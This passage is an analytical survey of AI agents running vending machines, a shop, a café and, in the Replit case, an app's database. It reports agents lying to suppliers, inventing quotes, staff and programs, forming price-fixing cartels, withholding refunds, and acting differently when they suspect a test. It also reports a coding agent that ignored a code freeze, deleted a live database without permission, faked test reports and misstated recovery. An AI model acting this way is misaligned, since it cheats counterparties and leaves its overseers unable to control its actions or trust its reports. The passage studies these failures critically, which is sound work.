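*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest and newest of these simulations. Each of five models managed 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan, in three separate runs. All 15 runs ended with more than the initial 40,000 yuan, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a fixed set of stock-control rules, averaging 309,000 yuan against 211,000 for the rules. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, and none of their 12 runs matched the rules.

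In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues are cautious about this result because stock levels and outside conditions had also changed. In some individual logs, agents corrected an error and then repeated it. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units each of a product when only three units were left in the warehouse, then corrected this by sending the three units to one machine. On day 168, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them the same way. A Kimi K3 agent ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about five weeks, although it already had more than 2,000 units of one of them in the warehouse. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common they are.

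AutoVend also gives a clearer measure of variation between runs. Every run used the same simulated world and random seed, so differences came from the agents' own choices and the sales that followed from them. The standard deviation of final assets was 46% of the average for Kimi K3 and about 11% for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Although those two were similarly consistent, Sonnet 5.5 finished with a third of the assets of GPT-6.1 Sol.

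### Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds

In 2026 the most striking reports about Vending-Bench were about agents that cheated. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought only from them and got a 40% discount, though it had also ordered from competitors. The agent also cited quotes from rival suppliers that appeared nowhere in the simulation. When it reviewed its year, it counted refunds it hadn't paid among its successes because withholding them had saved hundreds of dollars. These false claims clearly helped the agent make money, whereas the imaginary colleague in Anthropic's shop had served no obvious purpose.

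Agents can also collude in the Arena, a version of the test in which several of them run machines at the same location. TechFeed reports that they can email one another, trade and transfer money. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a rival's prices. The instructions encouraged ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, quotes an Arena prompt that threatens to shut down the less profitable agents.

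Anthropic found that part of Opus 4.7's training, in which it practised business skills and learned to withstand hostile agents, had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". The company removed that training for Opus 4.8. The lies and the refund tricks disappeared from Andon Labs' tests, but the new model was also easier to cheat and worse at bargaining. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that cartels disappeared too, but Andon Labs still found price-fixing, though less of it. In one run Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

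Anthropic's explanation accounts for both changes, since the same training could plausibly teach an agent to resist swindlers and to swindle others. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would train one model twice, once with the business material and once without, and run both versions many times.

Fable 5, released soon after, partly returned to the old behaviour. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive at best. The logs of Fable 5's reasoning are more informative, because in one run it called price-fixing "unethical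 and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

Cheating did not reliably improve a model's ranking. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. It finished behind Opus 4.8, which accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5, which never did.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5, which set the record on the solo test, also invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds in Andon Labs' simulations. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had said days before such reports appeared that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both can be true, because a model that seldom deceives across a broad set of tests may still deceive when its only goal is to increase its bank balance. The problem is not limited to Claude. In an Arena round in July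 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It finished first with about $7,400, narrowly ahead of Opus 5.

### What a simulated shop leaves out

Models often recognise that they are not dealing with real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude, but apparently because it thought the test might penalise it. Such a model might treat real customers better, or it might carry habits that earned money in training into a real shop. A test that the model recognises as a test can't show which it would do. Making simulations more realistic may help only a little. Anthropic reports that when the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to tell real usage data from synthetic copies of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time.

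The customers are also much simpler than real ones. In the original Vending-Bench they are a formula, so they can't talk the agent into a discount or ask for a tungsten cube. AutoVend's formula is better grounded because it is based on six months of sales records from 99 real machines. On weeks held back for testing, it reproduced total sales to within 0.7%, though its errors for individual machines in individual weeks added up to 47% of sales. Shi and colleagues assumed how its customers respond to price changes and did not check that assumption, so an agent that prices well in AutoVend might price badly in a real shop.

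A simulation also has no owner who might step in. During the FBI episode, the only response to the agent's refusals was an automatic reminder to carry on, and the run continued for nearly 700 messages after the first refusal. Someone in charge of a real machine would probably have noticed that it was empty, but the threats would also have reached a real Adrian Everett.

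## Later AI-run shops and a café: what better models and tools changed

Anthropic kept its AI-run office shop open after the losses and identity confusion of spring 2025. Its employees tried to fool the agent for fun, which simulated customers don't do. In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, with newer models, more tools and stricter instructions. Its partner Andon Labs went on to open a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where agents manage human staff. It is fairly clear which failures went away, but harder to establish why, because the companies changed several things at once.

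### Visible costs and a compulsory price check

Phase two replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic did not train either model for shopkeeping and added no defences against manipulation. Most of the changes were to the scaffold. The agent, still nicknamed Claudius, got a database for tracking customers, orders and deliveries. Its inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. It could open web pages to compare suppliers, set itself reminders, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still could not pay online itself, so a person had to check every purchase.

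Anthropic says one of the most helpful changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. In the spring, it had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic date. Under the rule, prices rose and waits grew longer, but both were more realistic. Looking up the wholesale price first lets the model base its quote on that price instead of guessing.

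The shop added a second machine in San Francisco and opened in Anthropic's New York and London offices. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. A new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom merchandise, much of which made a decent profit. Even some kinds of tungsten cube made money, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and began engraving the logos itself.

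Anthropic says its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts whatever model was running the shop. The company kept adjusting the set-up, too, and describes no clear boundary between the two phases. Running Sonnet 4.5 for a few weeks without the research rule would have helped to separate the model's effect from the rule's. Anthropic's account also leaves out the cost of running the models, which later proved large at the café.

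### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, received reports over Slack and ruled on financial decisions. After Anthropic added Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

Those figures make Cash look stricter than it was. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up the income entirely. Anthropic reports the number of these concessions but not their value, so the total given away could have risen or fallen. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

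Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable, even though its job was financial discipline. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported revenue so far of $2,649.20, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The error was small; the correct gap was $12,350.80.

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and so shared many weaknesses. A reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. Clothius may have been a more successful addition because it worked alongside Claudius and didn't have to judge it.

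The two agents sometimes talked until morning when left alone at night. In one exchange, Cash declared "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", and Claudius replied that this was the absolute pinnacle of achievement. They were celebrating revenue that had gone from nothing to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents, although the shop never had machines on more than two. Anthropic likens the episode to the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a pattern it had already described in its Claude 4 models.

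Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an earlier, darker case of the same drift. A CEO agent running on Sonnet 4 was waiting for Andon's staff to process refunds by hand. After about half an hour without an answer, its reasoning had become a list of capitalised declarations about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the destruction of its empire. It also created many useless notes and tasks in the same style. According to Andon, such language grows as models read their own output and each other's, and in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently. Both episodes fit that account, since nobody outside interrupted the agents. The simulated agent that wrote to the FBI had also been left uninterrupted. At Anthropic, firmer instructions eventually stopped the overnight conversations.

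### Half price would have been better

Andon's August report covers six models, more than 500 users and seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Sales had passed $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. The report's worst example began with a $1-per-item promotion that a Sonnet 4 agent called Happy Hour.

One customer asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, called Ben in the report, asked to buy this offer 1,000 times. The agent first misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When Ben corrected it, the agent agreed that he should get $50,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon counts this as a direct loss of $49,000. But the loss was in store credit, and the agent later cancelled the orders made during the promotion, so the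 shop probably lost far less in cash.

The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It was rating each customer's "trust" and "business" out of ten because a customer had asked it to, and Andon thought it was pursuing these scores harder than profit. The promotion ended after somebody asked whether it was financially viable. The agent then wrote an urgent message to Andon, estimating its costs at $493,345 against $40 of revenue. The model could work out that the promotion was ruinous, but it hadn't done so until someone asked. In the same message, it still listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", though he had paid with the shop's own credit.

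Andon found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often got it to pursue that goal again. Anthropic's research rule did much the same, but it applied to every request for a new product and did not depend on a well-meaning customer.

Agents running on OpenAI's models also made things up. Axel Backlund of Andon asked one running on GPT-5 how it was placing orders on Amazon. It described a nonexistent program that filled the shopping cart and waited for a human to click, and it gave the program's name and inputs. When Backlund threatened to shut the agent down, it promised to stop using the program but didn't admit that it had invented it. Another agent, running on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, invented people, as Claudius had in the spring. It claimed that a pricing team reviewed its prices. When asked for the members' names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none, then gave four. Andon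 says that in nearly all the deception it found, an agent invented something to satisfy a customer.

### Onions, a guard and an election

The better-run shop still got into trouble with unusual requests. An engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically. It found wholesale quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, settled on the midpoint of $0.65, and drew up terms for 400 pounds. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would pay the shop. Another employee then pointed out that the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans this kind of contract. Cash cancelled it and apologised for the "initial overreach".

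Few human shopkeepers would have known about that law, but a shopkeeper might have noticed that the deal was a bet on the price of onions with no margin for the shop, which contradicted Cash's own rule against margins under 50%. The research rule didn't prevent the illegal contract, because the agent had done its research and based the contract on what it found.

The offer of an illegal wage also began with an ordinary problem, when an employee claimed to have seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. It then asked the employee to be its security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the job anyway.

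Anthropic held a vote on what to call the new CEO agent, and an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". Somebody else claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this. After a further suggestion to change the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. Anthropic's team had to take back control and install Seymour Cash as planned. Claudius had accepted a claim it could not check, and then confused naming an agent with appointing a person.

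In all three cases, people who happened to be watching or to know the rules stopped the agents. That reflects well on the people in Anthropic's office, but a shop whose customers didn't point out its mistakes would have had less protection.

### What happened with new customers

As its own staff lost interest, Anthropic handed the agent to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters tried both the phase one and phase two set-ups. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the agent ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish, and announced that everything in the machine was available at "ZERO COST". According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the journalists talked it into something like a socialist revolution, and it gave away the PlayStation and other items. The trial ended after three weeks. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to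 social engineering*, reports that the agent lost more than $1,000.

Anthropic's original shop had lost at most a quarter of that in about a month, with an older model and fewer tools. The comparison is rough because the three weeks at the Journal combine two set-ups, and the losses may not have been split evenly between them. The reporters were also there to break the agent and had time for it that ordinary customers lack. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute all of the improvement in Anthropic's office to the new tools, and some of it probably came from customers growing bored.

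### Andon Market

On 10 April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, managed by Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras, and customers buy things by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna.

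The publicity makes it seem clearer than it is how much of this Luna does alone. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told NBC News that the agent had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000, but according to the same report, Andon's team opened its bank and email accounts, gave it a list of priorities before launch, and still approves significant purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, claims that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and that harder questions go to a "Board". The post was a response to a request for logs that would separate human decisions from the agent's, but a model's description of its own independence is a poor substitute for such logs.

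The early mistakes resembled those of the vending machines, on a larger scale. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, describes empty front windows, no sign, no price tags and many candles. Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* adds a surplus of toilet seat covers, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions muddled staff schedules. Luna told the station that it could turn a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and Stan reports that the store had not yet made a profit in mid-August.

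A reporter for SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in mid-September and found no other customers. Luna misheard a request for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and replied that the store didn't sell lollipops. Monitors in the shop showed that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. If the store kept losing money at that pace, about $8,000 a month, the rest would last until roughly the following spring. But the first months probably included one-off costs, and the figure may exclude rent. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, an attendant said that Anthropic and Andon would cover rent and operations for three years, and that the staff weren't pushing sales.

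A clerk named Felix told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and "then there's an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instruction to check something at the back, because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager" and said it was flexible when staff need time off.

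### The first dismissal

In August 2026 several outlets reported that Luna had fired an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and, according to SFGate, had also left the post during shifts and charged snacks to the store's card. Stan's account of the conversation logs suggests that Luna was close to the opposite of the ruthless machine portrayed in headlines about the firing.

Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the contract. Eventually Andon told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment, and people at Andon reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

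The policy was still in storage and Luna found it when told to look, so a larger store of notes would not have helped. The agent needed something to prompt the search, such as a scaffold that brings up the attendance rules whenever a worker clocks in late. Leniency may also have contributed, since the same agent kept offering help to someone who had missed the start of three-quarters of their shifts. Andon's question about fit was leading, so it is unclear from the logs what Luna would have decided after reading the policy on its own.

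Andon employs all the store's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent alone. This safeguard was little needed in this case, because the agent was slower to act than a human would have been.

### Andon Café

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained an outdoor seating permit and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas make the coffee and get their instructions over Slack.

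Mona's ordering went badly from the first week. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account, which says that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, including 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. On some days there was too much bread, and on others Mona missed the order and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu.

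Hanna Petersson of Andon blamed the limited context window, saying that once an old order drops out of it, the agent "completely forgets" what it has bought. That could explain duplicate orders but not the eggs, since remembering every past order wouldn't tell an agent that the kitchen has no stove. The canned tomatoes were a bad response to a problem the agent knew about. In both cases Mona seems to have reasoned from what a typical café needs, with too little information about this one. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) reports a different kind of error, in which Mona warned a barista about an event for 150 people that nobody had planned.

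The barista Kajetan Grzelczak, who set up the display of unwanted goods, told Euronews (2026) that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss", communicative and open to his ideas for the menu. Lichtenberg reports that, according to Lukas Petersson, the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

By May the café had taken about $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of just over $21,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes the agent as struggling to make a profit in a competitive trade, though much of the spending was on setting up. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, published on 12 November, reports that the café now records fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes. The $5,700 from the first few weeks works out at $200 a day or more. Ten purchases could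 match that only if each customer spent at least $20, so trade has almost certainly fallen since the opening, when curiosity brought people in.

Mona's mistakes also affected people outside the experiment. It applied to the police for the seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and they sent it back. When it got an order wrong, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". Willison considers this unethical because those suppliers and officials never agreed to take part, and argues that a person should approve any outgoing action that affects others. Andon had such a check in 2025. When a customer with an imaginary million-dollar budget asked a vending agent for new language algorithms, the agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing them, and a human reviewer stopped it from being sent.

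### Who is telling the story

Andon Labs runs these businesses, supplies much of what the public knows about them, and has a product to promote. The company profile *Andon Labs* gives the firm's aim as building safe organisations "without humans in the loop", and in September 2026 the firm opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco store except to market Andon Labs.

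Andon has publicized failures such as the $49,000 credit sale, though a company in its position could be expected to hide them. But funny failures also attract attention, so they may be overrepresented among the ones it publishes. Its claims of success need more caution. In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine. That is hard to reconcile with Andon's own estimate that a good human strategy would far outearn the best model in its simulated vending business, although results from the simulation may not apply to the office machine.

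The losses don't show that agents manage shops worse than people do. Human-run boutiques and cafés also lose money, particularly in their first year, and Andon did not give a human manager the same lease and budget for comparison. The new businesses were also much harder than the agents' earlier work of selling snacks to colleagues in an office, because the agents had to deal with staff, regulators and passers-by with no obligation to them. Petersson says his agents do better in simpler businesses.

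### Which fixes worked

The clearest success was in reducing sales below cost. In phase two, the model was shown the purchase price and web search results before it quoted a price, and its quotes became realistic. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it followed directly from this change. The Happy Hour agent shows that a newer model alone was not enough.

Stronger models have probably become harder to persuade. A visitor to Andon Market tried and failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie, and Luna refused to tell him its margins. When Fortune's journalists tested the Andon agent Vendo, one editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper, with the names of senior colleagues, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected it. An unsupported claim about a vote had fooled Claudius. However, these were single attempts against different agents, and newer models aren't always harder to persuade,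 as Claude Opus 4.8 showed in simulation.

Anthropic reported no further episodes in phase two of the agent claiming to be human. If the old agent would have had one such episode a month on average, at random times, the chance of three months without one would be about 5%. The lack of reported episodes is therefore some evidence that the problem became rarer. But a single episode is a weak basis for estimating a monthly rate, and nobody knows which change would have caused any improvement.

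Agents have continued to forget things through several changes of model. Luna lost track of its attendance policy, and Andon says Mona lost track of its past orders. The remedy for invisible purchase costs suggests a test for the café: give the agent a list of its current stock and open orders every time it shops, along with a description of the kitchen. If the agent then stops ordering surplus gloves, the problem was missing information; otherwise, a larger context window is unlikely to help either.

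## The Replit agent that deleted a live database, July 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them in ordinary language, deleted a live database of company records with one command. The shop and café agents, by contrast, mostly lost money a little at a time. The Replit agent was working for Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin posted about the project on X almost every day, so the public record is unusually detailed, but The Stack points out that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events.

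### Nine days in July

Lemkin began on 10 July, according to the timeline in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), which is based on his posts. He doesn't write code and worked entirely through prompts, a practice called vibe coding. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. He sounded delighted in his early posts, which are quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had a prototype within hours, and he wasn't annoyed when three and a half days of building cost $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly subscription.

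Rebholz reports that the agent had already caused trouble on 13 July, when it added invented people to the database and overwrote the database without asking. On 16 July it turned out to have based test results on values written into the code instead of on real data, and it described itself as "lazy and deceptive". Lemkin wrote that the agent spent all of 17 July, Day 8, covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it lied about a unit test, an automatic check of one small part of a program. One report falsely showed almost every system working, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

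Lemkin had also ordered a code freeze, an instruction to leave the code unchanged until further notice. Software teams use freezes to protect a working version, often just before a release. Lemkin's freeze also covered the agent's other actions.

When Lemkin returned to the project, the database was empty. Accounts differ on whether this happened on day 8 or day 9, and there is support for both. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post of 18 July, which is headed "Day 9" but places the deletion after the end of the previous day's work. Rebholz says he discovered it in the early hours of the 18th. The agent first said that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that "something happened between then and now", according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025). When questioned, it said it had run a database command without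 permission and had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. LatestLY dates the post reporting this 18 July and The Register dates it 19 July, probably because of time zones, so he seems to have had the data back within about a day. Hackaday wrongly reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

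According to SaaStr's own account, the deletion came after "100+ straight hours" of work. Spread over 10 to 17 July, that is more than twelve hours a day, which is plausible given that Lemkin called the app addictive. Taken literally, it would mean four days without sleep. heise online reports the 100 hours as working time lost, but since the rollback succeeded, they are better understood as the time Lemkin had put in.

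### One database, and a freeze made of words

Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so any experiment ran on the real records. According to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, sharing one database made changes simpler. SaaStr concedes in its account that it had never occurred to the team that the test and live databases would be the same. A professional developer would probably have checked, but Replit was selling the service to people who weren't developers.

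The agent named the command as "npm run db:push". In projects of this kind, it normally changes the structure of a database to match the definition in the code. It can delete records when it removes or rebuilds a table, though that is not its purpose. Developers routinely run such commands on test copies without losing anything of value.

The freeze was also weaker than it sounds, because nothing in the scaffold stopped the agent from running a command that violated it. Lemkin gave the instruction in the conversation, and a similar rule in replit.md, a project file of standing instructions, told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. A file is better than a chat message because the scaffold can load it again after the conversation has grown too long. But both only add text to the model's prompt, where everything else in the history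 also affects what the model does.

If the agent's login has no permission to alter the live database, the database rejects the command whatever the model decides. A written rule only makes a forbidden command less likely, and even a small chance adds up over a long run. The chance was not small with Lemkin's agent, since he complained of it "constantly ignoring code freezes" in the post announcing the deletion.

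Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters "not to do this", but repeating the order didn't help. The Register quotes the remark just after describing 4,000 fictional people the agent had created, so "this" may have meant inventing data. SaaStr's later account instead ties the warnings to the freeze.

It is unclear whether the rule was in the prompt when the agent ran the command. The agent quoted replit.md afterwards, but that shows only that it could read the file by then. If the rule was missing, the scaffold had failed to supply it. The more worrying possibility is that the model had the rule in its prompt and produced the forbidden command anyway.

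The agent also lacked information about recovery. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that it had no access to the proper internal documentation. However, The Stack found that Replit's public quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit (2025) had announced previews of saved states and a "time travel" feature in May, and Neon, which supplied the databases, had described how Replit could rewind a database to any point in roughly the past week. But the project used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic also released in May, so their training could hardly have covered the new features. In many other systems, undoing a code change leaves the database as it is, and a model without the documentation could easily have assumed that Replit worked the same way.

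### "I panicked instead of thinking"

The best-known line in the case is the agent's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*: "I saw empty database queries. I panicked instead of thinking." Many reports repeated this as the cause of the deletion.

The agent's statement that it panicked is weak evidence of the cause. When a model explains an earlier action, it has no record of the computation that selected the command, and it writes a plausible continuation of the text in its prompt. In human writing, people who have to account for breaking something important often say that they panicked. Reasoning that the model wrote before acting would be better evidence, though still imperfect, but the quoted screenshots show explanations written afterwards to an angry user.

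Much of the agent's confession also came from Lemkin's questions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" In LatestLY's account, the agent answered "Yes" and then repeated his sentence almost word for word. It rated the disaster 95 out of 100 because he asked for a score.

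A model can produce such an apology for something it never did. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blog's author falsely told ChatGPT that it had advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive, and ChatGPT apologised. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots produce apologies by echoing the kinds of things people say, and give reasons to doubt that chatbots can apologise at all.

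In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke suspects that Lemkin had routinely pressed the agent until it agreed that it had made things up. He advises against this, arguing that a history full of admitted mistakes makes the next mistake more likely. He offers no experiment, but the dictionary test by Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors in a history reduced later accuracy, at least for models that didn't reason before answering.

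None of this makes everything in the confession false. The statements have to be checked one at a time:

| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It deleted the production database | Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from it |
| It ran "npm run db:push" without permission | Plausible, but no full command log is public |
| It destroyed records of 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | SaaStr gives the same figures |
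| Recovery was impossible | False, since the rollback worked |
| It destroyed "months of work" | The app was about a week old, but the records may have taken months to collect |
| It "panicked" | None |

It is also unclear which step deleted the records. The agent wrote that it ran the command because the database appeared to be empty. If the records were already gone, an earlier step must have deleted them. If they were still there, a faulty query made the database look empty, and the command then deleted them. Masad's statement fits both versions, because the agent could have taken the earlier step too. Replit could probably have found out by checking the database's state at successive times that night to see when the records disappeared. Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that the company promised a postmortem.

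The sequence of commands is enough to explain a second deletion that month. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a user's account of asking Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. The missed error message accounts for the whole loss, and the agent's frantic apologies afterwards don't help explain it.

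In Lemkin's case, Replit could rerun the event. Its rollback restores the conversation as well as the code and the database, so engineers could restore a copy of the project to the moment before the command and let the agent continue many times. In half the runs, they could make the database query return the records instead of an empty result. If the agent usually ran the command after an empty result and seldom otherwise, the empty result triggered it. This test would be much easier than one in Anthropic's shop, because an agent working alone on a database doesn't need people to improvise new replies.

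### Did the agent lie and cover it up?

Lemkin accused the agent of both. SaaStr's account puts "lied" in quotation marks but also states outright that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Everyone agrees that the agent made false statements. Showing deliberate concealment would also require evidence that the model had the truth available and produced the falsehood to keep that truth from Lemkin. The simulated shops sometimes produced such evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical in its reasoning and later considered a more respectable name for it. No comparable evidence about the Replit agent is public.

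The agent's first message, that "something happened" to the database, is the most plausible example of a cover-up. If the deletion command and its result were still in the prompt, the message was seriously misleading. But the agent mentioned the time since Lemkin had last logged in, which suggests he had started a new session. If the command was no longer in the prompt, the message was a reasonable description of an empty database. The prompt from that step would show whether the command was still there.

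The claim about recovery doesn't fit a cover-up well, because the agent had already acknowledged the deletion and the claim made the damage look worse. Missing documentation explains why the agent might have thought a rollback impossible, but it doesn't fully explain the agent's further claim to have destroyed all versions of the database, which was fabricated. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit called it a hallucination. Replit would naturally prefer that word to "lie", but it fits what is known.

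Some reports changed the order of events, which made the cover-up look more elaborate. SFist reported that the agent fabricated reports and user data to hide the deletion. In the dated posts, the fake reports and invented people appear between 13 and 17 July, before the deletion. No clear date is available for the 4,000 fictional people, though Lemkin listed them among the agent's other errors.

Whatever caused them, the earlier fabrications hid bugs from Lemkin. An agent trained to finish tasks and pass tests can learn to insert data that makes a broken feature look finished, without any plan to mislead whoever reads the results. Lemkin couldn't rely on the agent's reports in either case, but the remedy may depend on the cause. Better documentation should reduce false statements that come from ignorance, but it would do little about an agent that had the facts and withheld them.

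Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie." He said that if he had known this, the same things would still have happened, but he would have challenged the claim about the database and found it to be wrong. Vanlightly goes further and argues that recovery should not depend on the agent that failed, since the false belief behind the damage can also spoil the repair. Replit users could start a rollback without the agent, but Lemkin relied mainly on the agent for advice about the platform, and he nearly took its word.

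### What Replit changed

Masad contacted Lemkin on the Friday of the first posts and promised a refund. On 20 July he wrote publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and would make the agent search the company's documentation. He also pointed to the existing one-click restore and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code.

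Replit soon launched the separate databases, initially in beta, and then the planning mode. According to SaaStr, the company also strengthened the restore function. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez later described the system of copies and versions that makes an agent's actions reversible.

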